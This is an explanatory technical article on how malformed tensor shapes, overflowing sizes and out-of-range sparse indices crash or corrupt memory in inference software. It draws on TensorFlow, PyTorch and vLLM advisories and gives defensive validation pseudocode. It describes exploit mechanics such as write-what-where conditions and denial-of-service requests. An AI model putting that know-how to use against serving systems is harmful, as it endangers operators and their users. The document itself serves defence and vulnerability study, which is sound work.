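# Malformed tensors and resource exhaustion in machine-learning inference systems

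## How a request becomes tensors, and who can send a bad one

Inference means running a trained machine-learning model on an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, to compute an output. Almost everything in that computation is a tensor, a multi-dimensional array of numbers that the computer stores as a block of memory plus a description of its layout. The description includes the tensor's shape, the list of its dimensions. The number of dimensions is the tensor's rank, so a shape with two entries has rank 2. Multiplying the dimensions gives the number of elements, which the software uses to work out how much memory to allocate and where in it to read and write.

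An inference runtime, such as TensorFlow, PyTorch or llama.cpp, loads the model and runs its kernels, the compiled routines that each carry out one tensor operation on a processor or GPU. The runtime often sits inside a serving engine, such as vLLM or NVIDIA's Triton, which accepts requests from many users and schedules them. Programmers write most kernels in C++ or similar languages, which do not stop a routine from reading beyond the end of a block of memory. If a shape, index or size is wrong and the code does not check it, the kernel may crash, expose memory or corrupt it. Even a correct shape can be too big for the machine. Adversarial examples are a different problem, in which an attacker adjusts an input so that the model returns a wrong answer while the software works as designed.

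### How a tensor sits in memory

*PyTorch internals*, by the PyTorch developer ezyang (2019), distinguishes a tensor from its storage, which users see as one thing. The storage is the physical block of memory, with its size and element type. The tensor records a shape, a starting offset and a set of strides, which give the block its logical meaning. Several tensors can share one storage. For instance, taking the second row of a matrix copies no data but creates a new tensor whose offset points partway into the existing block.

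OpenMV's *Shape and strides*, a manual page for programmable cameras, uses an example array with two rows, 1 2 3 and 4 5 6, in which each element takes one byte.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Data pointer | address of the first byte |
| Shape | (2, 3) |
| Strides | (3, 1) |
| Element type | unsigned 8-bit integer |
| Block of memory | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |

A stride is the distance to step through memory in order to move one place along a dimension. Moving down a row here means skipping three bytes, and moving right a column means skipping one. To find an element, the software multiplies each index by the stride of its dimension and adds up the results:

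offset = (index 0 × stride 0) + (index 1 × stride 1) + …

With rows and columns numbered from zero, the element in row 1 and column 2 is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 bytes past the start, where the value is 6. NumPy, the standard Python array library, uses the same formula with strides in bytes, so an array of this shape with four-byte integers would have strides (12, 4). PyTorch counts strides in elements.

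The formula does not include the block's size, so it can give offsets past the end of the block. This array has no row 2, but the formula places that row's first element at offset 6, the first byte after the block. If the description gave the shape as (200, 3) over the same six bytes, the last element would be at offset 599. A bounds check prevents such accesses by testing that an index or size lies within the allocated block before the program touches memory. Without this check, the kernel makes an out-of-bounds read, which can leak data, or an out-of-bounds write, which can corrupt it.

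According to ezyang, anyone writing a PyTorch kernel should first check the dimensions of the inputs, without skimping, and then allocate the result. The order matters because a kernel usually derives the size of its result from the shapes of its inputs, so a bad shape that the check misses also makes the allocation wrong. A bad shape takes little work to make because, as OpenMV notes, reshaping and transposing change only the description of the data, not the data itself.

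### From HTTP to kernels and back

vLLM, an open-source serving engine for language models, divides the work among several processes. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, an API server handles the HTTP traffic and prepares the inputs, an engine core schedules the requests, and one worker per GPU runs the model. A typical machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes. The client influences sizes in nearly all of them.

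The API server first parses the HTTP request. The client controls the length of the body and sets numbers that later act as sizes. The max_tokens field caps the length of the answer, and n sets how many independent answers to generate for the same prompt. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that the engine commits memory, processor time and GPU time in proportion to n.

The server then decodes the input, which can take up far more memory than the data it received. Images and audio arrive in compressed form, or as a link from which the server downloads them. The client controls the file, including the header that gives a picture's dimensions or a recording's sample rate. A false sample rate can make a clip look short when its audio frames actually need several gigabytes of memory. vLLM also lets clients supply embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which a model first converts text or images. These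 can be sent in a sparse form, which lists only the non-zero elements and states the full shape separately. According to the vLLM developers, a payload of a few hundred bytes can then expand into hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM has configurable limits for all these cases.

The server runs ordinary text through a tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens, numbered fragments of words. Longer text produces more tokens, so the client indirectly controls how many there are. The model uses each token's number to look up a row in a table of embeddings. A tokenizer that matches the model produces only numbers that have a row in the table. But *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's walkthrough of the code as of August 2025, describes how a prompt may also reach the engine as ready-made tokens or embeddings. The server then has to check values that its own tokenizer did not produce.

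The engine core queues the request and picks a set of requests for the next pass through the model. It uses continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave a shared batch after each generated token. It also assigns each request space in the KV cache, GPU memory that holds intermediate results for every token of every active request. The worker then builds the input tensors. As Gordic explains, it joins all the chosen sequences end to end into one long sequence and uses position indices and masks to keep each user's tokens apart. A wrong index at this stage could therefore point to another user's data. The length of the combined sequence depends on many clients at once, up to a per-pass token budget that *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025) describes as fixed.

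The kernels then run the batch through the model's layers, taking their sizes from the tensors built in earlier steps and from the weights in the model file. The engine samples a new token for each sequence, converts it back to text and checks whether to stop. A sequence ends when it reaches the model's length limit or the client's max_tokens, or when it produces a special end token or a stop string that the client chose. The client therefore also influences how many times the loop runs.

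Some servers accept tensors directly. The Open Inference Protocol lets clients send them over HTTP or gRPC, a binary protocol for calls between programs. KServe's *Open Inference Protocol (V2 Inference Protocol)* presents it as a common interface across machine-learning frameworks. Under KServe's *Open Inference Protocol API Specification*, the client gives each input tensor a name, an element type and a shape, and may attach the elements as raw bytes in row order. The amount of data must match the shape and type. The client supplies all three, so the server must compute the expected size correctly to detect a mismatch.

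### Attackers and outcomes

An API client can only send requests, but these can include text, media, numeric fields and, on some servers, whole tensors. The client may not need an account. vLLM's API key protects only certain groups of endpoints, and the vLLM developers list one endpoint outside them that gives access to the same inference functions without a key. They advise operators to put the server behind a proxy that allows only the endpoints they mean to offer.

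A supplier of model files controls much more. The file contains the shape of every weight tensor and, in formats such as TensorFlow's SavedModel, the computation graph, which lists the operations to run. Anyone who uploads a model for others to download has this control, as does anyone who can write to the folder from which a server loads its models.

Large models run as several processes, often on several machines, which pass tensors to one another over a network. An attacker who can reach one of the ports used for this internal traffic can send data that the receiving process treats as coming from another of the model's processes. Operators may not know that such a port is open. PyTorch's coordination service, TCPStore, listens on all network interfaces by default, and vLLM can start it even when all the processes run on a single host.

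The harm from any of these attackers takes one of four forms.

- **Crash.** Sometimes the program touches memory it may not touch and the operating system kills it. Sometimes it halts itself through an assertion failure, a deliberate stop when a condition the programmer relied on turns out false. In a shared engine one user's crash is everybody's: GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describe a vLLM flaw in which a single malformed request for structured output, meaning an answer in a prescribed format, shut down the engine for all current and later users.
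- **Memory leak.** The term here means that data escapes to the attacker. (Programmers also use it for memory that a program fails to release, which is a different fault.) The threat feed CraftedSignal lists CVE-2026-65918, an out-of-bounds read in the GIF decoder of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, which can crash the program or disclose neighbouring memory.
- **Memory corruption.** An out-of-bounds write changes data that belongs to something else, and a skilled attacker can sometimes turn this into control of the process. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, records such a case in PyTorch's loader for model checkpoints, the files that store a model's weights.
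- **Slowdown.** The server stays up but has no memory or processor time left for its other users. Slowdowns and crashes are both denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable or unusably slow for its legitimate users.

### What counts as a vulnerability

A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10. A formula computes it from judgements about whether the attack works over a network or only locally, whether it needs privileges or a user's help, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

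OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2025* (2026) describes a denial of service in vLLM through best_of, a field for requesting several candidate answers. It scores 6.2 under CVSS version 3.1 and 6.9 under version 4.0, with no harm to confidentiality or integrity and high harm to availability. Both scores oddly treat the attack as local, although the field belongs to a web interface. Entering "network" instead would raise the version 3.1 score to 7.5, enough to change its label, since vLLM's *Security Policy* puts denial of service in a "moderate" class that typically runs from 4.0 to 6.9.

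Before anyone scores a flaw, the project has to accept it as a security issue, and projects base that decision on published rules about whom their software trusts. The TensorFlow project treats a model as a program. A computation graph's operations are powerful enough that loading someone else's graph amounts to running their code, so the project advises people to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. The author of a model file that crashes TensorFlow could therefore have done the same harm more simply. The project accepts memory corruption as a security issue only when an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". It never accepts a model exhausting the server as a security issue, reasoning that models can do this in many ways and that operators have rate limits and restart monitors.

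The project considers untrusted input files safe to process if they are in PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV or a few other formats, and tells users to sandbox the rest, including video. It therefore treats a memory flaw in the GIF decoder as a vulnerability, but not the same flaw in a video decoder.

This is a demanding standard, and the project's past advisories show how much it excludes. TensorFlow's advisories are numbered up to 200 for 2021, 170 for 2022 and 20 for 2023. One from 2021 covers a pooling operation that crashes when its size argument is zero or negative. The model's designer normally fixes that argument and an API client can't change it, so under the present rule the crash would be an ordinary bug. That seems right for this case, but many people download models from strangers and run them without a sandbox, and for them the excluded flaws are real vulnerabilities.

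PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, also equates models with programs, and it says the distributed features are for internal communication only. For speed, these features have no authorization or encryption, accept connections from anywhere, and execute the work they receive without checks. The policy states that none of this is a vulnerability, and TensorFlow takes the same position on its own distributed server. Both projects' software therefore does little to stop an attacker who can reach an internal port, and the defence is the operator's firewall.

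Two PyTorch records show how these rules apply. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) describes a crash in a max-pooling function, scored 5.5, but notes that the flaw's existence is still in doubt, citing the project's warning about unknown models. The checkpoint flaw in OSV's 2026 record also needs a malicious file, but it works in weights_only, a restricted loading mode that PyTorch had described as secure as far as it knew. This flaw scored 8.8, and the developers fixed it in version 2.10.0. It scored higher because it may allow code execution. Whether anyone disputed a flaw depended more on what the project had promised than on the damage.

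Projects also disagree about denial of service. vLLM treats it as a vulnerability of moderate severity. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* accepts reports about its server but excludes bugs that lead to denial of service, and it tells users not to expose that server to untrusted networks. The same crash could receive a CVE in vLLM but be handled as an ordinary bug in llama.cpp, so CVE counts are a poor way to compare the two.

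NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* places Triton behind a gateway on a trusted network, where it handles only requests that another component has already validated. The same guide tells developers of models and backends to treat values from a request as untrusted even when the caller has logged in, and to limit input size, execution time and concurrency. A gateway can check who sent a request and how many bytes it contains, but it won't necessarily have the tensor shapes each model expects, so the serving engine or the kernel usually has to check those.

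## Errors in computing the size of a tensor

Programs compute a tensor's memory size using fixed-width integers, usually 32 or 64 bits, which can overflow when the product of the dimensions is too large. Errors can also occur when a dimension is zero or negative, a tensor has the wrong rank, or two tensors have incompatible shapes.

### Products that do not fit

An unsigned 32-bit integer holds values from 0 to 4,294,967,295 (2^32 − 1). When a multiplication gives a larger result, the processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which equal the remainder after division by 2^32. This is called an integer overflow. For example, a tensor of shape (65,536, 65,537) has 4,295,032,832 elements, but a program that computes the count in 32 bits gets 65,536.

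A 64-bit integer has a far higher limit, but a client can still exceed it with two ten-digit dimensions. If both are 2^32, their product is 2^64, which wraps around to 0, so the program treats the tensor as empty.

A product that overflows can wrap to a value larger than either factor. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, 65,536 times 98,304 gives 2,147,483,648, so a program can't reliably detect an overflow by testing whether the product is smaller than its factors. The byte count can also overflow when the element count does not. A tensor with 2^30 elements of four bytes each needs 2^32 bytes, which wraps to 0 in 32 bits.

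The damage depends on where the program uses the wrapped number. Suppose a kernel allocates its output from the wrapped count of 65,536 elements but loops over the real dimensions, 65,536 rows by 65,537 columns. With four-byte elements, the allocated block has 262,144 bytes, but the full loop would write about 17 gigabytes. The last element of the first row already falls outside the block, and the kernel then keeps overwriting adjacent memory until the process crashes. If something ends the loop before a crash, the process continues with corrupted data, which is worse. If the kernel uses the wrapped number for both the allocation and the loop, it stays inside the block but returns a result of the wrong size.

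A later check may also detect the inconsistency and halt the program. This happened in TensorFlow's SpaceToBatchND, which cuts an image into blocks, moves them into the batch dimension, and computes a new shape for the output. NVD's *CVE-2022-29203 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an overflow in both the handwritten kernels for this operation and XLA, TensorFlow's compiler. The operation used the overflowed result to allocate the output, and an assertion then failed. The developers fixed the bug in version 2.9.0 and in three older release lines. OSV's *CVE-2022-29203* (2022) gives it a severity score of 5.5, assuming a local attacker and harm only to availability.

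NVD likens this flaw to one in a 2021 TensorFlow advisory about overflows in operations with large shapes. The developers fixed the earlier flaw in version 2.7.0, but the same mistake remained elsewhere. After SpaceToBatchND, it turned up in the much more common reshape operation. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* describes a crash there when the number of elements overflows.

Ordinary input can cause an overflow without an attacker. A signed 32-bit integer, which can also hold negative numbers, only goes up to 2,147,483,647. GitLab lists a 2023 flaw in which TensorFlow multiplied the number of frames in a recording by height, width and colour channels. A Full HD frame with three channels has 6,220,800 values, so the product fits for 345 frames but overflows to −2,142,570,496 at 346. A screen recording at ten frames a second reaches that length in about 35 seconds.

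Wider integers help only if every function involved uses them. According to GitLab, a TensorFlow function that finds a common shape for differently shaped inputs crashed on values too large for 32 bits, although its designers meant it to handle 64-bit values. Another flaw GitLab lists, fixed in 2023, let a program access memory out of bounds because two pieces of code used integers of different widths.

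### Zero and negative dimensions

A dimension of zero is often legitimate, as when a batch has no items left or an object detector has found nothing in a picture. The tensor then has no elements, and allocating no memory for it is harmless. But a kernel may divide by the dimension, for instance to work out how many elements belong to each row. On common server processors, dividing an integer by zero raises an exception, and the operating system kills the program. Unix systems report this as a "floating-point exception" (FPE) even when the program was dividing integers, so many advisories have "FPE" in their titles.

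In 2021, division by zero was a common error in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and small devices. Of 18 consecutive advisories in TensorFlow's index for that year, 15 concern this error in TensorFlow Lite's convolutions, pooling, padding, splitting and other routine operations. One research team from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 reported all of them.

A zero dimension can also make an assertion fail. GitLab describes such a case in Convolution3DTranspose, a layer that enlarges three-dimensional data such as video or medical scans. The people who reported it built a model with only this layer, which worked on expected inputs but crashed on an input with a zero dimension. Unlike the pooling crash in the previous section, where the model's designer sets the bad argument, this crash needs only a bad input to a non-malicious model, which an API client may well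 be able to send.

A tensor's dimensions can never be negative, but many libraries accept −1 in a reshape request to mean "work this one out from the others". The code therefore has to accept −1 there and reject it everywhere else. Testing only the product of the dimensions is not enough, since a shape of (−2, −3) appears to have six elements.

C++ programs also mix signed integers with unsigned ones, which cannot be negative. The 64 bits that represent −1 as a signed integer represent 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 as an unsigned one. If a function checks that a signed size is below some maximum and then converts it to unsigned, a size of −1 passes the check and becomes that larger number. An attempt to allocate that much memory fails, usually with a crash. If the code adds one to the converted size before allocating, to make room for an extra item, the sum wraps to zero and the allocation succeeds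 but provides no usable space.

In four advisories published in 2021, TensorFlow attributed bugs to this conversion. It fixed them all in version 2.6.0. One bug made StringNGrams, which joins neighbouring pieces of text, fail while allocating memory. Another crashed non-maximum suppression, the step in which an object detector discards overlapping boxes. The remedy is to check the value against a lower limit as well as an upper one before converting it.

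### The wrong number of dimensions

A kernel for images typically expects a tensor of rank 4, with dimensions for batch, height, width and channels. If it receives a tensor of rank 2 and looks up the fourth dimension, it reads past the end of the tensor's list of dimensions, before it has accessed any of the data.

TensorFlow's quantize_and_dequantize function imitates low-precision hardware by rounding a tensor's values to a coarser scale and converting them back. Its axis argument selects the dimension along which the scale may vary. NVD's *CVE-2020-15265 Detail* explains that before version 2.4.0, an invalid axis led the kernel to look up a dimension beyond the tensor's rank, which could crash the program.

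Other bugs in the same family of operations took much longer to find, so fixing one missing check evidently did not lead anyone to all the others. The family's name appears in nine entries of TensorFlow's index between 2020 and 2023. The axis flaw was followed by out-of-bounds reads in several variants, then assertion failures, a heap overflow (an overrun of a dynamically allocated block) and, in 2023, another out-of-bounds read.

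Many operations expect a scalar, a single number with rank 0, and fail when they get a list. GitLab describes this failure in SobolSample, which generates evenly spread random points, and in Unbatch, which splits a batch back into separate requests. The developers fixed SobolSample twice in 2022 because the first patch missed another instance of the same assumption. SdcaOptimizer needs inputs of rank 2 and crashed on anything else.

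A wrong rank can also cause crashes other than assertion failures. With XLA, for example, ParallelConcat crashed on a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, when its shape argument had rank 0.

### Inputs whose shapes must agree

Sometimes each tensor is valid but the combination is not. ResourceScatterUpdate takes a table, a tensor of indices that selects rows of the table, and a tensor of updates with the new contents of those rows. The updates must include one full row for every index, so the shape of the indices must be a prefix of the shape of the updates.

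According to NVD's *CVE-2021-37655 Detail*, TensorFlow did not fully check this relationship, so an attacker could make it read outside the allocated data. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-37655 log* says the code only checked whether one tensor's number of elements divided the other's. Suppose there are four indices and eight update values. These pass the check because four divides eight. But if each row of the table has five values, four rows need twenty update values, so an operation that goes on to read full rows will run past the end of the updates. Arch Linux classifies the flaw as information disclosure and lists version 2.6.0 as the first without it.

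The required relationship is often more specific than equality, which makes it easy to get wrong. GitLab notes that one of TensorFlow's unbatching operations needs an index tensor with three times as many elements as the size of its first dimension, and crashed on any other number. The Bincount operation, which counts how often each value occurs, accepts weights only if they have the same shape as the data or no elements. With XLA, it crashed on any other shape.

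A programmer can also confuse two sizes that are equal in most tests. A convolution in TensorFlow Lite advanced its position in memory by the number of input channels instead of the number of output channels. This made no difference when the two were equal, but when there were more input channels than output channels, the convolution wrote past the end of its buffer. The shapes were valid, so validating the request would not have prevented the overflow.

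### The TensorFlow record from 2021 to 2023

The following counts group the entries in TensorFlow's advisory index by the type of error named in their titles. Some titles name two errors and count twice, while others, such as those about null pointers, fall outside these types.

| Error named in the title | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access or heap overflow | 53 | 23 | 4 |
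| CHECK or other assertion failure | 17 | 60 | 0 |
| Division by zero | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| Integer overflow or sign conversion | 12 | 23 | 1 |
| All advisories | 200 | 170 | 20 |

The clearest change came between 2021 and 2022, when out-of-bounds errors fell from about a quarter of all advisories to about a seventh, and assertion failures rose from under a tenth to over a third. One possible explanation is that the code had more checks by then, so a bad shape halted the program instead of corrupting memory, which would be a partial improvement.

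Another possible explanation is that different people were looking, with different tools. The security teams of Qihoo 360 and Baidu reported most of the 2021 entries. In 2022, 42 of the 170 entries credit researchers at Brown University, and one student at the Beijing Institute of Technology reported ten assertion failures in a single batch. The titles aren't enough to separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly true. Because the numbers depend so much on a few teams, the table isn't a reliable measure of how safe the code was in each year.

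The counts also miss some errors. The 346-frame overflow appears to be the 2023 entry titled "Segfault when opening multiframe gif", which does not give the cause. If so, the error was in handling one of the few formats that TensorFlow tells users are safe to accept from untrusted sources. The Convolution3DTranspose crash is missing from the index, although GitLab lists it under 2023.

The index ends with the twentieth entry of 2023, an out-of-bounds read that affected versions up to 2.12.0. GitLab's list has an empty heading for 2024 and nothing for 2025 or 2026. The errors probably didn't stop so suddenly. Under TensorFlow's current policy, most crashes of this sort count as ordinary bugs and get no advisory. Anyone who runs TensorFlow now learns less from its advisories than in 2022 and has to follow the release notes as well.

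### When the check is the weakness

Most of the assertion failures in the table come from CHECK, a C++ macro that tests a condition and, if it is false, prints a message and halts the whole process. DCHECK does the same in debug builds, which developers use for testing, but does nothing in normal builds, according to NVD.

The quantize_and_dequantize flaw arose because the function that looked up the size of a dimension tested for an invalid axis with a DCHECK, which the compiler left out of the version that people installed. A developer reading the source would have seen the check and might have relied on it.

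Developers use a DCHECK here because programs call such small functions extremely often, and a test on every call would slow them down. A DCHECK finds mistakes during development and does not slow the released program, so it suits a condition that only a bug in the program itself could break. It does not protect against an invalid axis from outside the program, which someone can send however thoroughly the developers have tested.

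Replacing the DCHECK with a CHECK would remove the out-of-bounds read but create a denial-of-service vulnerability, because an attacker who can choose the value could halt the process. Every request running in that process would fail, and the server would have to reload the model before it could answer new requests, after which the attacker could send the same short request again.

The code can instead return an error to the caller. In TensorFlow kernels, a macro called OP_REQUIRES does this. If its condition is false, the kernel records an error and stops, and the rest of the process continues.

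| Test in the kernel | Effect of a bad shape in a production build |
|---|---|
| None | The kernel accesses memory out of bounds |
| DCHECK | The same, because the build leaves out the test |
| CHECK | The process halts and every user's request fails |
| Returned error | The faulty request fails and the others continue |

A CHECK is still much better than no test. It turns a possible leak or corruption of memory into a crash, which is easy to notice and leaves nothing for an attacker to read. Halting is the right response when a program detects that its own memory is already inconsistent, since any error message would be unreliable. However, using CHECK on a value from a client is a mistake.

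Code can't always return an error where the problem appears. A function that returns only the size of a dimension can't also report that the dimension doesn't exist, so the caller has to check the axis beforehand. Creating a shape poses a similar problem. TensorFlow's index for 2022 includes CHECK failures that occurred when code built an invalid or overflowing shape, before any kernel had used it. Code that handles untrusted shapes therefore has to validate the raw numbers before building the shape.

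### The same error in vLLM

In November 2025, a few years after TensorFlow's advisories, OSV's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) recorded a version of the same error in vLLM. The flaw concerns the embeddings that a client may send in place of an image. These embeddings form a tensor with one row for each position that the image occupies in the prompt. The length of each row must equal the model's hidden size, which is the number of values the model uses to represent one token.

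vLLM checked that the tensor had the right number of dimensions but did not check their values. A tensor of rank 2 with rows of the wrong length therefore passed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) explains what happened next. If the model supported image embeddings, the engine crashed when it tried to copy them into the prompt's own table of embeddings, because the rows did not fit. If the model did not support them, the engine crashed too. In that case a further validation step did find the problem, but it ran inside the engine, where a failure stopped the service for everyone. A correct check in the wrong process had the same effect as a CHECK.

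The flaw was present from version 0.5.5 until version 0.11.1 fixed it, a span of 33 releases. It scores 6.5 under CVSS version 3.1 and 8.3 under version 4.0, both for an attack over the network by a user with ordinary access. According to OSV, operators who could not upgrade could either use an API key to restrict access to trusted users or turn off every kind of input except text. The second option prevents a model that understands images from receiving them.

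The first fix mainly restricted which servers accept embeddings as input. According to vLLM's release notes for 0.11.1, loading text and image embeddings now requires a flag, so a server refuses them unless its operator sets it. This protects most installations, since few need the feature, but it doesn't protect those that do.

The current code also contains the check that was missing. vLLM first tests the number of dimensions (the rank), then compares the last dimension with the model's expected hidden size. The order matters because the last dimension is the hidden size only if the rank is right. If either test fails, the code raises an error that includes the shape it received. A comment in the code explains that it tests both because embeddings with the right rank but the wrong hidden size could pass the initial checks and crash the model later.

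vLLM's documentation still warns that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine, and tells operators to set the flag only for trusted users. Operators should treat the warning as current. It may be out of date, but the developers may have good reason to keep it, because the comparison runs only if the calling code supplies an expected hidden size, which is optional.

### A validation routine

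The pseudocode below checks a tensor that arrives as a shape and a block of raw bytes. The specification, `spec`, comes from the model and the operator, never from the request. It gives the rank, the element size in bytes, a memory limit, and a non-negative minimum and a maximum for each dimension. Division rounds down. All variables are signed 64-bit integers, so the request parser must already have rejected any number too large for that type.

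```
function validate(shape, data_bytes, spec):
    if length(shape) ≠ spec.rank:
        return error("wrong number of dimensions")

    limit = spec.max_bytes ÷ spec.element_size
    count = 1
    empty = false

    for i from 0 to spec.rank − 1:
        d = shape[i]
        if d < spec.min[i] or d > spec.max[i]:
            return error("dimension out of range")
        if d = 0:
            empty = true
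        else if count > limit ÷ d:
            return error("tensor too large")
        else:
            count = count × d

    if empty:
        count = 0
    if data_bytes ≠ count × spec.element_size:
        return error("data does not match shape")
    return count

function validate_scatter(table, indices, updates):
    row_shape = table.shape without its first dimension
    if updates.shape ≠ indices.shape followed by row_shape:
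        return error("shapes do not agree")
    return ok
```

The routine prevents overflow by comparing count with limit ÷ d before it multiplies, so no intermediate result can exceed the limit. With a memory limit of one gibibyte (2^30 bytes) and four-byte elements, the limit is 268,435,456 elements. For the shape (65,536, 65,537), count is 65,536 after the first dimension. Dividing the limit by 65,537 gives 4,095, which is less than count, so the routine returns an error. It rejects a shape of (2^32, 2^32) at the first dimension, even if the specification sets no tighter maximum.

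The routine handles zeros separately for two reasons. Dividing the limit by a zero dimension would crash the program. And if a zero set the count to zero, any later dimensions would pass the check however large they were, although the program may still multiply them when it computes strides. GitLab lists a 2022 TensorFlow flaw with this combination of a zero and very large dimensions.

For vLLM's embeddings, the specification would set the rank to 2 and both the minimum and maximum of the last dimension to the hidden size. The second function makes the comparison that ResourceScatterUpdate lacked, for the usual case in which every index has its own row of updates. It compares whole shapes, so it rejects a tensor that has the right number of elements but the wrong shape.

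The API server should run these tests before passing the request to the engine, so that an error reaches only the client that caused it. The kernel then has to use the count the routine returned, both to allocate memory and to set its loop limit. If it multiplies the dimensions again in a narrower type, the product can overflow again.

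## Indices that point outside a tensor

Some operations use the values in one tensor as positions in another. The validation routine in the previous section does not make these operations safe, because it checks a tensor's shape and amount of data but not its values. A list of four indices has the same shape whether its last entry is 3 or 9,000,000.

Gather copies chosen rows or elements out of a table. Embedding lookup is a gather in which the token numbers are the indices. Scatter writes new values into chosen positions. Converting a sparse tensor to a dense one is a kind of scatter, since the program starts with a block of zeros and writes each non-zero element into its place.

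A gather with an out-of-range index reads outside the table and may copy neighbouring memory into its result. A scatter with such an index writes outside the table, which is usually worse. Checking indices takes more work than checking a shape, because a program has to read every index, whereas a shape has only a few dimensions however large the tensor is.

### A sparse tensor with one bad index

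The simplest sparse format, COO (short for "coordinate"), stores the coordinates and value of each non-zero element. A COO tensor of shape (3, 4) might list only two elements, but its dense form has 12, at offsets 0 to 11, and takes up 48 bytes at four bytes per element.

| Row, column | Value | Offset in the dense block | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | 1 × 4 + 2 = 6 | inside |
| 4, 1 | 9 | 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 | outside |

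The conversion allocates 48 bytes, fills them with zeros and then works through the list. It correctly writes the 5 at offset 6. Without a bounds check, it then writes the 9 at offset 17, which starts 20 bytes past the end of the block. Whoever supplied the tensor chose both the value and the distance. Security researchers call this a "write-what-where" condition, which is more dangerous than an overrun that fills adjacent memory with whatever comes next. An attacker may be able to replace an address that the program later uses to find its next instruction.

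Testing only the final offset would miss some errors. The position (0, 6) also gives offset 6, which is inside the block but belongs to row 1, so a write there would replace the 5. Each coordinate therefore needs its own test, which should also check for negative numbers because they point to memory before the block.

```
function validate_indices(positions, values, shape):
    if length(positions) ≠ length(values):
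        return error("positions and values do not match")
    for each position in positions:
        if length(position) ≠ length(shape):
            return error("wrong number of coordinates")
        for i from 0 to length(shape) − 1:
            if position[i] < 0 or position[i] ≥ shape[i]:
                return error("index out of range")
    return ok
```

Compressed sparse formats need further tests. They store a list of where each row begins and ends instead of a row number for every element. An example in PyTorch's *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* has the row boundaries 0, 1 and 3 but only two values. These boundaries assign elements 1 and 2 (counting from zero) to the second row, but there is no element 2. PyTorch reports an error because the last boundary must equal the number of values, but the programmer explicitly asked for the check in this example.

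### When PyTorch stopped checking

PyTorch calls these rules sparse tensor invariants. The vLLM advisories differ on when PyTorch turned the checks off. A 2025 advisory attributes this to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0, while a January 2026 follow-up dates it to about version 2.0. PyTorch's records show that these were two different changes.

PyTorch can check sparse tensors when a program builds them. *torch.sparse.check_sparse_tensor_invariants*, in the documentation for version 2.2, already describes these checks as off by default. A programmer can turn them on for the whole process, for one section of code or for a single call.

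When loading sparse tensors from a file, an older version of PyTorch always validated them, whatever the general setting, but only after rebuilding all of them. The delay was needed because one file format supplied the indices only after the tensors that used them. A user's report, *Unable to load sparse tensor*, probably shows what happened before the developers added this delay. The user had saved a correct tensor with ten columns, but loading it produced an error citing a column index of about 4.9 quintillion. The check had apparently read memory that did not yet contain the indices.

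PyTorch 2.8.0 removed this protection. Its release notes list the change under "Performance" and describe it as skipping the validation of sparse tensors loaded from external storage. So the follow-up advisory is roughly right about tensors that a program builds itself, but 2.8.0 is the version that matters for vLLM, because vLLM loads its clients' tensors from serialized data, the form PyTorch uses to save tensors to a file.

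The release notes do not give a figure for the time saved. According to a comment in the older code, validating compressed formats requires a slow pass over the data on the CPU and may also require copying the data from another device, such as a GPU.

Besides speed, test failures were an obstacle to leaving the checks on. When the developers added the general setting, they enabled it everywhere and ran PyTorch's own tests. *Add check-sparse-tensor-invariants flag to Context* reports that 4,293 tests failed, 2,744 stopped with errors, and only 1,557 passed. PyTorch itself had been building sparse tensors that broke the rules. The developers later marked these results as outdated because related changes had dealt with the problem, but they kept the checks off by default.

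### Three flaws in vLLM's prompt embeddings

vLLM lets a client send a prompt as embeddings instead of text, an option separate from the image embeddings in the previous section. The security company Corgea reproduces the advisory on the first flaw, CVE-2025-62164, in *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE*. The server decoded the client's data and loaded it with PyTorch's restricted weights_only mode. It then confirmed that the result was a tensor of floating-point numbers and converted it to dense form. Nothing tested the indices, so a malformed sparse tensor caused an out-of-bounds write during the conversion. Researchers at AXION Security found the flaw.

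The restricted mode served its purpose, which is to stop a file from running its own code as it loads. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) warns that this mode does not prevent denial of service. It also says that a successful load can still produce indices that cause an out-of-bounds access when later code builds a sparse tensor from them. PyTorch thus leaves the calling program to check the indices.

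OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* lists the affected versions as 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1. The range probably starts at 0.10.2 because that version adopted PyTorch 2.8. If so, upgrading a dependency made vLLM vulnerable without any mistake in vLLM's own changes. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the flaw "important" rather than "moderate" because it corrupts memory and an attacker can reach it over a network without logging in.

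As with image embeddings, the fix in 0.11.1 turned the feature off by default, but the conversion still accepted bad indices on servers that enabled it. The vLLM developers acknowledged this in a second advisory, which appears in Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, and added a check that indices are non-negative and within bounds.

OSV's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) records the remaining flaw and lists version 0.13.0 as the first without it. The record dates from June 2026, more than five months after OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) published the developers' second advisory, so an operator who watched only for new CVE numbers would have learned of the incomplete fix late.

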